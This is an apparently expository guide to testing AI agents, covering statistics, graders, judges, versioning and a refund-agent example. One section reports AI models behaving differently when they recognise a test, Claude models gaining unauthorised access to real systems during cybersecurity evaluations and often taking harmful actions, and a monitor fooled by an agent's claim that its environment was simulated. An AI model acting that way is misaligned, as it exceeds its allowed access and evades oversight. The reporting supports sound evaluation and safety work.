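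For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, the agent passes when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, and fails when it reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. The shop keeps testing while the score is between those limits. Twenty successes in a row are enough for the agent to pass, and five failures in a row are enough for it to fail.

A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 to separate these two rates. By Wald's formulas, the sequential test needs about 54 on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for 80%, but the formula in the paper yields 54.) The average is highest, at about 80 runs, when the true rate is around 85%.

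Bhardwaj tried AgentAssay on five models in online shopping, customer support and code generation. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%. A reduction that large is plausible for agents far from the pass/fail threshold, since an agent that never fails would finish after 20 runs instead of 100. The reduction is likely to be much smaller for an agent close to the threshold.

AgentAssay's other main result comes from comparing what it calls behavioural fingerprints. The software reduces each trace to 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what the run cost. It then tests whether the typical fingerprint has changed between versions. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this detected 86% of changes where a comparison of pass rates detected none. The method gets more information from each run because a trace records far more than a pass or fail.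 But a changed fingerprint is not necessarily a regression. If a new prompt leads the agent to check the delivery date before each refund, the fingerprint will change, but the shop may consider this an improvement. The method is therefore better suited to helping developers decide what to investigate than to blocking a release.

The shop can't get the same saving by running an ordinary test and checking it repeatedly, because each check gives a lucky or unlucky streak another chance to cross the threshold. With five evenly spaced checks, a standard two-sided test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate gives false alarms about 14% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, starts from the problem that ordinary intervals may not hold if the evaluator keeps watching them and uses the data to decide when to stop.

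"Anytime-valid" methods remain correct whenever the tester stops. Many use e-values, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) recommends when testers choose their next cases based on earlier results. An e-value resembles the money a bettor holds after starting with $1 and making a series of fair bets against the claim that the agent is acceptable. If the claim is true, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester who rejects the agent at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting an acceptable agent, however often they check the results.

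Early stopping requires the runs to be set up carefully. The Bayesian approach in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) assumes that the tasks come in random order and that the model does not change during the test. If the shop put its easiest claims first, the agent could pass before it reached a hard one.

### What old traces can and cannot test

Bhardwaj claims that checking traces the company has already recorded can bring a further saving of up to 100%. According to the paper, four of AgentAssay's six kinds of test can use these traces without extra model calls.

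Some of these checks are useful. Suppose the shop introduces a rule that the agent must look up an order before refunding it. Software can search last month's traces for refunds without a lookup, and any it finds are actual violations. Old traces also show which tools the agent has never used, and developers can use them to try a new scoring method on familiar cases.

Two of the four kinds of test can require new runs of the agent, which cost money. One compares the agent's decisions on related inputs. For example, the refund decision should stay the same if a customer rewords a complaint. To check that, the shop needs a run on the reworded complaint, and must pay for one if it doesn't already have it. The other is mutation testing, which here means changing the agent itself, such as by deleting an instruction. The altered agent has to run before its results can be scored.

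More importantly, old traces cannot show what a changed agent would do, because the old version produced them. If a developer deletes the refund policy from the prompt and then rechecks last month's traces, the results will be the same as before. Bhardwaj concedes in a theorem that regression testing needs new runs of the new version, and that only the old version's results can come from storage.

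The shop also cannot get round this by feeding the recorded messages to the new version, because the recording stops being useful once the new version behaves differently, and those differences are what the test is meant to examine. If the new version asks the customer for a photograph of the cracked kettle, the old trace contains no photograph and no reply to the request. The claimed saving of 100% therefore applies to audits of past behaviour, not to tests of whether an edit has made the agent worse.

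### Rare and severe failures

Some failures are unacceptable even at a very low rate. An overall success rate of 99% doesn't make it acceptable for the refund agent to give one customer another customer's home address. If the shop runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no such leak, that limits how high the leak rate is likely to be, but doesn't prove that it is zero.

Let the true rate be *p*. The chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

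(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, after 3,000 clean runs the shop can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it handles 50,000 conversations a year, that still allows for as many as 50 leaks. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs, which would cost $900 at 3 cents each or $150,000 at $5 each. A single leak in 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

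The rule also depends on the test conversations resembling real ones. Testing an agent with three thousand polite questions about kettles reveals very little about how it will handle a customer who insists that their sister's order is their own. Testers can find failures faster by including many such difficult conversations, but they will then be measuring the failure rate for difficult conversations rather than for the shop's usual traffic.

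Making failures like these impossible in the harness usually takes less work than measuring how rare they are. If the order lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders, no output from the model can make that tool reveal someone else's address, and an ordinary unit test can check the restriction.

### Reliability beyond the success rate

A success rate leaves out much that the shop would want to know, such as how the agent copes when a tool breaks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups, based on ideas from safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

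| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use similar kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other resource use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of the success rate survives when tools time out or return errors |
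| | Environment | How much survives when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Wording | How much survives when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
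| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen |

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool faults. One set of tasks, GAIA, involves general research with a web browser and files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and cancellations.

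Their main finding is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration did improve noticeably, and recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the airline tasks. Most models handled the tool faults well, but many still did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

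Part of the main finding follows from how the researchers define reliability. They wanted metrics that do not depend on accuracy, so they measure the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task, and average this over tasks. An agent that fails every time scores 1, just like an agent that succeeds every time. If a new model raises the success rate on a task from 0% to 90%, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.64, even though the new model is more useful. The overall reliability score also leaves out the safety metrics, which clearly improved, because the researchers did not want an average to hide rare disasters. The evidence is also fairly narrow. Each set of tasks was run with only one harness, and only 26 airline tasks remained after those with known errors were removed.

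More recent results suggest large but uneven progress. In the 20-run tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5%, compared with 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-6 Astra reached only 58.3%, while the older GPT-5.4 reached 65.4%. Performance also varied widely by type of business. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of runs on retail tasks and 50% on travel bookings, so a shop and a hotel could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

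Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by their main symptom. In 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 97% of GPT-6 Astra's, the agent did not recover after a tool returned an error, a lookup found nothing or the system refused an action because some condition was not met. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handle faults well, but the faults they injected were technical errors such as time-outs, many of which an agent can overcome by trying again. Trying again doesn't help when the payment system rejects a refund because the order number is wrong. The shop's evaluation suite should therefore include plenty of claims with mistyped order numbers, missing records and refunds that the system will refuse.

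## Deciding what counts as a correct result, and whether tests predict production

A success rate is only as reliable as the method used to mark each run right or wrong, which engineers call a test oracle. A request can have several acceptable outcomes. For example, a shop's customer with a cracked kettle may also want the delivery fee back and mention halfway through that the kettle was a gift. Benchmark developers deal with this by writing an answer key for each task, but nobody writes one for requests to a live service. The shop has to combine several partial substitutes, which miss different failures.

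### Checking the final state

One substitute is to check the database after the conversation rather than the conversation itself. As Rabanser and colleagues describe, τ-bench does this by comparing the final database with a target state. For the kettle, the test passes if the database shows exactly one new refund, of $38 for order A173, and no other changes. This catches wrong sums, duplicate payments and refunds on the wrong order, whatever steps the agent took.

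The check misses anything that isn't recorded in the database. If the agent pays the $38 but also promises a free replacement that the shop doesn't offer, it still passes the test. It also passes if it guesses the right answer without checking the facts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agent's changes to the database broke the policy even when the final state was correct.

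When the right response is a refusal, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes a test that checks only the database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calculates that such an agent would score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. The shop can prevent this by also requiring that the customer receives an explanation.

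The target state can itself be wrong or arbitrary. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of customer-service tests with emotional customers, reports that a manual review of its 580 tasks found 101 that needed correction. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) describes a subtler problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers upgrade their cabin. It doesn't say whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. Gaps like this affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of runs on those seven tasks and 65% on the others, partly because it tended to choose a defensible reading that differed from the one in the answer key.

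The benchmark's next release revised 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven. However, it did not change the policy, and it gave two tasks opposite answers to the upgrade question. A shop whose policy says "returns within 30 days" should decide whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery before anyone writes an answer key.

### Rules that must hold in every run

Some requirements, which engineers call invariants, apply whatever the customer asks. For example, refunds on an order must not exceed the price paid, and an order lookup must come before every refund. Software can check invariants without an answer key, so the checks work on new tests as well as old traces. These checks are not sufficient, because an agent that refuses every customer would pass them all.

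A rule becomes more useful if the tester also records whether each task's request should change the database. Im tested this on 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, using agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of them by hand and found 11 in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify. The rule caught all 11 without calling a model.

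The rule performed much worse on other mistakes. The two graders found 53 conversations in which the agent had wrongly handled the decision to change data, and the rule caught only 24. Most of the 29 it missed involved a change that was due but had the wrong content or came at the wrong time. For the shop, such a rule would catch a refund to a customer who deserved none, but not a refund of $83 instead of $38. The final-state check caught 40 of the 53.

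### Metamorphic tests

Checking that a reworded complaint gets the same refund decision is an example of metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists proposed in 1998. The tester doesn't need to know the right decision, only how the decisions on two related claims should compare. In the notation of *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), if *x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁, and *f* is the system under test, then

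*f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂)

For the refund agent, *f* would be the decision and the amount paid. In other relationships, the output should change. Moving the delivery date to before the return period should turn a refund into a refusal, and raising the price above $100 should send the case to staff.

One relationship can generate any number of tests without further labelling. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports on about 560,000 tests, based on 36 relationships, of three older models on language tasks. On average, 18% of the tests failed. When the researchers examined 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults. Some paraphrases had changed the meaning, and some pairs of answers differed but were both acceptable. The shop can largely avoid the second problem by comparing refund amounts instead of the wording of the replies.

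An agent that refuses every claim also passes the rewording test, because its decisions never change. If an agent grants a claim in 95% of runs, two runs on the same text will disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), so a single disagreement doesn't show that the wording mattered. The shop needs to run each version several times and compare the refund rates.

### Human grading

A person reading the whole trace can notice failures that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a misleading promise or an insulting reply. The drawbacks are cost and disagreement between graders.

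Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people independently looked for defects in 80 conversations, and agreed on 72 of them (90%) about whether there was a defect. That sounds better than it is. Defects were rare, so two people marking at random, at the same rates as these graders, would have agreed 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

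κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is about 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one grader missed a real defect that the other caught.

In Im's study, agreement between the two graders (kappa) was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. It was only 0.31 on whether the agent had complied with the policy, even after the graders had met to agree on their criteria. If two people can't agree on what a policy requires, an automated compliance score means little.

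### A second model as judge

A model judge receives a transcript and grading instructions and returns a verdict, often with reasons. It can read thousands of conversations overnight and assess things a database check cannot, such as whether an explanation is clear. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

Im had GPT-4.1 mini judge each of the 2,160 conversations twice, without the policy or an answer key. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the final-state check in only 56.2% and passed 92% of the conversations that the check failed.

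The final-state check matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in an estimated 82% of conversations, and the judge matched them in 58%. Passing every conversation unread would have matched them in 57%. Nearly all the judge's errors were passes that should have been failures.

Im then tried stronger judges on the 120 labelled conversations, with and without the policy in the prompt:

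| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule on whether a change was due | 0 | 2 |
| Final-state check | 0 | 9 |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the good conversations as failures. Eleven forbidden changes is a small sample, and all the judges came from one company, so another model or prompt might do much better. The shop would have to measure that itself.

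Sometimes the judge's notes describe a problem that the surrounding software fails to report. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automated gate that decides whether a run passes flagged none. Zhang and colleagues then examined the judge's notes on 220 conversations. The notes described a suspected bug in 125 of the conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation.

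The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The gate used none of these scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but they have not tested this. Their conversations came from a test generator that favoured difficult cases, so the gate might miss a smaller share of defects in ordinary traffic.

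#### Known biases

Many judges compare two answers instead of grading one. According to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), earlier research found that the order of the answers, their length and the model family that produced them can affect the verdict. A team comparing two versions of its agent can present each pair in both orders and use a judge from a different model family than the agent's.

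Examples in the judge's prompt can also skew its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the proportion of example verdicts that were "yes". Too many "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one dataset and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. Too many "no" examples had no comparable effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four different sets of them, though it found that individual verdicts remained unreliable even then.

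#### Calibrating a judge against people

To calibrate a judge, the shop could have two people label 200 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then resolve their disagreements. It would use some of the conversations to choose a model and improve the prompt, and keep the rest for a final test. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, followed this procedure with 21 examples for choosing the judge and 86 for the final test. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.84 for some labels and between 0.30 and 0.46 for others. The researchers dropped two labels that scored below 0.3.

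For the shop, the important results are the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it catches) and its specificity (the share of good conversations it passes). With these, the shop can correct the failure rate that the judge reports. Zhang and colleagues use a formula from epidemiology:

true failure rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge marks 6% of conversations as failures, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%. The estimated true failure rate is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or 10.5%.

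This correction works badly for a weak judge. Im's figures imply that GPT-4.1 mini had a sensitivity of about 8% and a specificity of about 97%. The denominator is then less than 0.05, so an error of one point in the reported rate moves the estimate by more than 20 points. Sensitivity is also hard to measure when failures are rare. If the shop's 200 conversations include only 20 failures and the judge catches 8, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 22% to 61%.

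#### When the judge changes

A judge is also a model, so its calibration applies only to the version that the shop tested. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of four model families grade how well passages answered search queries. They used the same prompts for every version and compared the grades with human ones.

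With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised exact agreement with people from about 23% to 39%, but the newer model got some judgements wrong that the older one had got right. The paper reports this loss as 6.7% of the earlier correct judgements. However, its agreement figures imply that 6.7% is a share of all judgements, which would be about 29% of the ones Llama 3 had right.

Other upgrades made the judge worse overall. With the same prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on the other. With a more structured prompt, the same replacement improved agreement slightly. Grading search results is quite different from grading refunds, but changing the judge can shift the shop's scores too. If the shop changes the judge and the agent in the same week and the score rises four points, it can't tell which change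 was responsible. It should keep its human-labelled conversations, recalibrate whenever the judge changes, and have the new judge rescore the old agent's runs before comparing versions.

### Whether the test cases resemble real ones

A perfectly graded test can still be a poor predictor of how an agent will behave in production. Without extra safeguards, Im's agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Im suggests the rates may differ because the airline tasks include many more requests that the agent should refuse.

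The same effect could mislead the shop. Suppose its agent wrongly pays one in five ineligible claims and makes no other mistakes. If half of the test claims are ineligible, the measured error rate is 10%. If only 5% of real claims are ineligible, the error rate in production is 1%. The shop should therefore measure the error rate for each kind of claim separately and weight the results by each kind's share of real claims. It should also keep checking those shares, because ineligible claims could become more common once customers learn that the agent sometimes pays them.

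Most tests of support agents also use a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start, cooperated when the agent made mistakes and never became truly frustrated. A real customer might write only "it's broken" and expect the agent to find the order.

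*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The shop therefore can't correct its simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points. It needs some tests with real people who resemble its customers.

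### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if a detail in a test, such as an order numbered TEST-001, shows that the scenario isn't real. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports increased signs that the model recognises evaluations. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how careful it is with real customers.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

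An outside partner had built the tests, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incident dates from January 2026. Anthropic began looking for such cases only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic found three of the incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and it found the fourth in August.

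Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that everything was simulated, but it later changed its assessment. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its test and added clearer signs that the outside systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A third model, which Anthropic used only internally, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

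Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, the result doesn't show what they would do in a real one.

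The investigation also found a weakness in a model that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. On the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the model flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The shop could check its own judge for this weakness by removing the refund agent's explanations from some transcripts and comparing the verdicts.

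### Keeping tests isolated

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks partners who test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

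A refund agent needs the same separation on a smaller scale. If the test copy has a password for the live payment system, it can send real money to test customers. The shop should give the test copy access only to a dummy payment system, block its connection to the live one, and have software confirm both before each run.

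## Versioning and reviewing changes to an agent

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. If the shop tests its refund agent on Monday and someone edits the prompt on Tuesday, Monday's success rate comes from a version that no longer handles claims.

Change control for ordinary code has five steps: save the edit as a new version, read the differences from the previous version (the diff), run the tests, approve the change and record it. Changes to an agent need the same steps, but each version has to cover much more than code, and it is much harder to tell from the diff what the change will do.

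### What belongs in a version

Many teams do not keep track of their prompts. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of real projects in which developers documented only 21.9% of prompt changes. An easy remedy is to keep prompts in the same version-control system as the code. If a customer complains about a refusal from March, the shop can look up the instructions the agent had at the time.

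That is necessary but not enough, because many other things affect what an agent does. *Promptware Engineering* recommends recording whatever a developer would need to replay a run: the prompt with its examples, the model version and sampling settings, and the conversation with its tool results. The conversation belongs in the run's trace. The rest belongs in the agent version, along with several other parts that can change while the prompt file stays the same:

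| Part | What to record | A change that leaves the prompt file alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its exact dated name | The provider points a general name at a newer model |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits | A developer lowers the reasoning effort to speed up replies |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and arguments | A colleague rewrites the description of the refund tool |
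| Harness | The code version | The harness starts shortening long conversations sooner |
| Memory | A dated copy | The agent saves a note about how to handle a claim |
| Reference data | A dated copy of the policy documents | Staff upload a new delivery policy |

Software can compute a hash of all of this, a short string that changes whenever any part changes. If the harness writes the hash into every trace, the shop can tell which version of the agent handled each customer.

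*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, recommends freezing copies of data that one system takes from another, but warns that frozen copies go stale. If the shop takes a month to test a new delivery policy, the agent quotes the old one during that time. Facts that change daily, such as stock levels, are better fetched through a tool, so that the trace records the value the agent received.

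### Memory changes behaviour without a release

An agent with memory can start behaving differently even though nobody has released a change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way this happens, which it calls procedural drift: the agent finds a clumsy workaround for a problem and keeps it as standard procedure. Suppose the shop's order lookup fails for an hour, and the agent saves a note to ask customers what they paid. The note stays after the lookup is working again, so the agent keeps relying on customers' answers to work out how much they are owed.

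The change can also be gradual. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites research in which routine interactions weakened the limits on what an agent does without asking, though no single step looked like an attack.

Memory also means that restoring an old prompt may not restore the old behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this with an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini. Its prompt originally described it as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to concise and decisive, let the agent build up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description. A second model scored how decisively the agent responded to five risky tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious payment.

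The original agent scored 2.0. With the new description and the memories it scored 7.0, and after the old description returned it still scored 5.4. The share of the change that survived was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment was very small and used only one model family. It had no condition in which the careful agent met the same users, so it cannot separate the effect of the edited prompt from that of users who praised speed. Even so, anyone who checked only the prompt would have thought the rollback had worked.

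The shop should therefore save a copy of the memory with each version. Restoring that copy would also erase the new address a customer gave on Wednesday, so it makes sense to store customer facts separately from notes on handling claims, and to roll back only the notes. Each note should link to the conversation it came from. Without that link, nobody can tell that the advice to ask customers for the price dates from a one-hour failure.

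### Why reading the edit is not enough

A reviewer can trace an edited number through the code, but cannot do the same for a sentence in a prompt.

Machine learning engineers met this problem well before language-model agents existed. Sculley and colleagues called it the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In their example, a model makes predictions from many input signals, and if the typical values of one signal change, training may give all the others different weights. They extended the principle to training settings, the choice of data and "essentially every other possible tweak".

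Editing a prompt does not retrain the model, but it has a similar effect because every model call includes the new sentence.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, measured such side effects. The experiment compared five versions of a prompt on three kinds of task: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about format. Each kind had 30 test cases. These are the numbers that Qwen 2.5, a small open model, got right:

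| Prompt | Extraction | Cited answers | Instructions | Total of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| With a short general introduction | 4 | 24 | 20 | 48 |
| With generic rules added | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| With a full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| With guidance written to avoid conflicts | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

The generic rules hardly changed the total but cut correct cited answers from 26 to 9. The full prompt raised the total by 15 but reduced correct cited answers by 10, so a team that looked only at the total would have released it. On Llama 3, another small model, the same generic rules raised correct cited answers from 19 to 22. No reviewer could have predicted these opposite effects from the text of the rules.

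The size of these effects may not carry over to current models. Both tested models were old and small, each case ran once, and the baseline prompt was weak at extraction. The check on cited answers also covered only citation marks and expected words.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that adding harmless-sounding phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" was associated with worse performance on maths, though it describes its results as preliminary.

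Editing a prompt can change an agent's score even when the edit doesn't change the prompt's meaning. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) made ten copies of a prompt that differed only in their spacing. On 240 test questions, the score of one small model, Phi-4-mini, changed by between −1.7 and +4.2 percentage points. If a team rewrites a paragraph of a prompt and the score rises three points, the gain may have nothing to do with what the new wording says. Testing a few copies of the old prompt with trivial changes would show how large a gain has to be to suggest a real improvement.

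### Counting what an edit breaks

If two versions of an agent handle the same *N* test claims, the change in accuracy is

(claims repaired − claims broken) / *N*

Suppose an edit repairs 14 of 200 claims and breaks 9. Accuracy rises by 2.5 points, but the average doesn't show that nine customers would now get a wrong answer.

In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which an agent repeatedly tests a memory system, diagnoses its failures and edits it. They counted the answers that edits fixed separately from those that edits broke. In two of the set-ups, 17 of 28 edits aimed at the stage causing most failures raised the score, compared with 1 of 42 other edits. But the well-aimed edits did not break fewer answers than the others, largely because they changed parts that every question relied on.

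Some apparent repairs were due to chance. When the researchers retested one system without changing it, a third of its earlier failures became correct answers. Across the systems, 50% to 96% of the edits that the loops accepted changed the score by no more than the normal variation between tests.

The proposed remedy is to accept an edit only if it fixes more answers than it breaks, counting only the changes that persist when the test is repeated. Combined with two other measures, it raised accuracy on unseen questions by about three to five points and made results much more consistent between runs.

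The shop should also read the nine broken claims, because a clumsy apology and a $90 overpayment each add one to the count. A reviewer learns much more from those claims than from the edited sentence.

In ablation, a developer removes one line from an existing prompt and reruns the tests to see what changes. Sculley and colleagues recommended regularly doing the same with input signals to find those a system could do without. Removing one line at a time can mislead when lines overlap. If two sentences both tell the agent to check the delivery date, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless even if the agent needs one of them.

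Testing every pair of lines would avoid this, but a 60-line prompt has 1,770 pairs, which would take about 320,000 runs at 181 runs each. It is more practical to remove lines one at a time and test pairs only where two instructions overlap or conflict.

### The Claude Code review of April 2026

The best-documented example of these problems involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After weeks of complaints that the agent's work had got worse, Anthropic published a review, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on April 23, 2026. The review traced the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the models.

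| Change | In effect | Checks before release | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Internal evaluations, which showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Users complained |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, use by staff | Engineers investigated for more than a week |
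| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations | Engineers removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations |

Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests correctly showed that the medium setting was slightly worse but much faster. The company judged this trade-off worthwhile and made medium the default, but users disagreed. Anthropic then made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and the company eventually changed it back to high.

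The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. Cached text is cheaper to process again, but the cache expires after an hour, so Anthropic decided to delete the agent's older reasoning once, when the session resumed, to send less text. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. Each deletion also made the cache useless for the next request, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

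Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic calls an idle session a corner case. Willison (2026), a developer who blogged about the review, had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated he spent more time in them than in new ones.

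The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it to make Claude Opus 4.7, released the same day, less wordy. The instruction passed every evaluation in the original set. During the later investigation, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction. The review gives no margin of error, but a chance result is less likely to appear in both models. Small drops also take many runs to detect. For the shop's agent, which has a 93% success rate, reliably detecting a three-point drop would take about 1,500 runs of each version.

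#### Why the complaints looked like noise

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times. Users with short sessions never encountered the bug, and those who had set the effort level by hand were unaffected by the first change. Anthropic's dates imply that none of the three problems was active between April 10 and April 16, so a user could have seen the agent get worse, recover and get worse again within two weeks.

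InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. A shift like this is easier to measure than whether an agent seems less clever, though the review does not confirm every claim in the audit.

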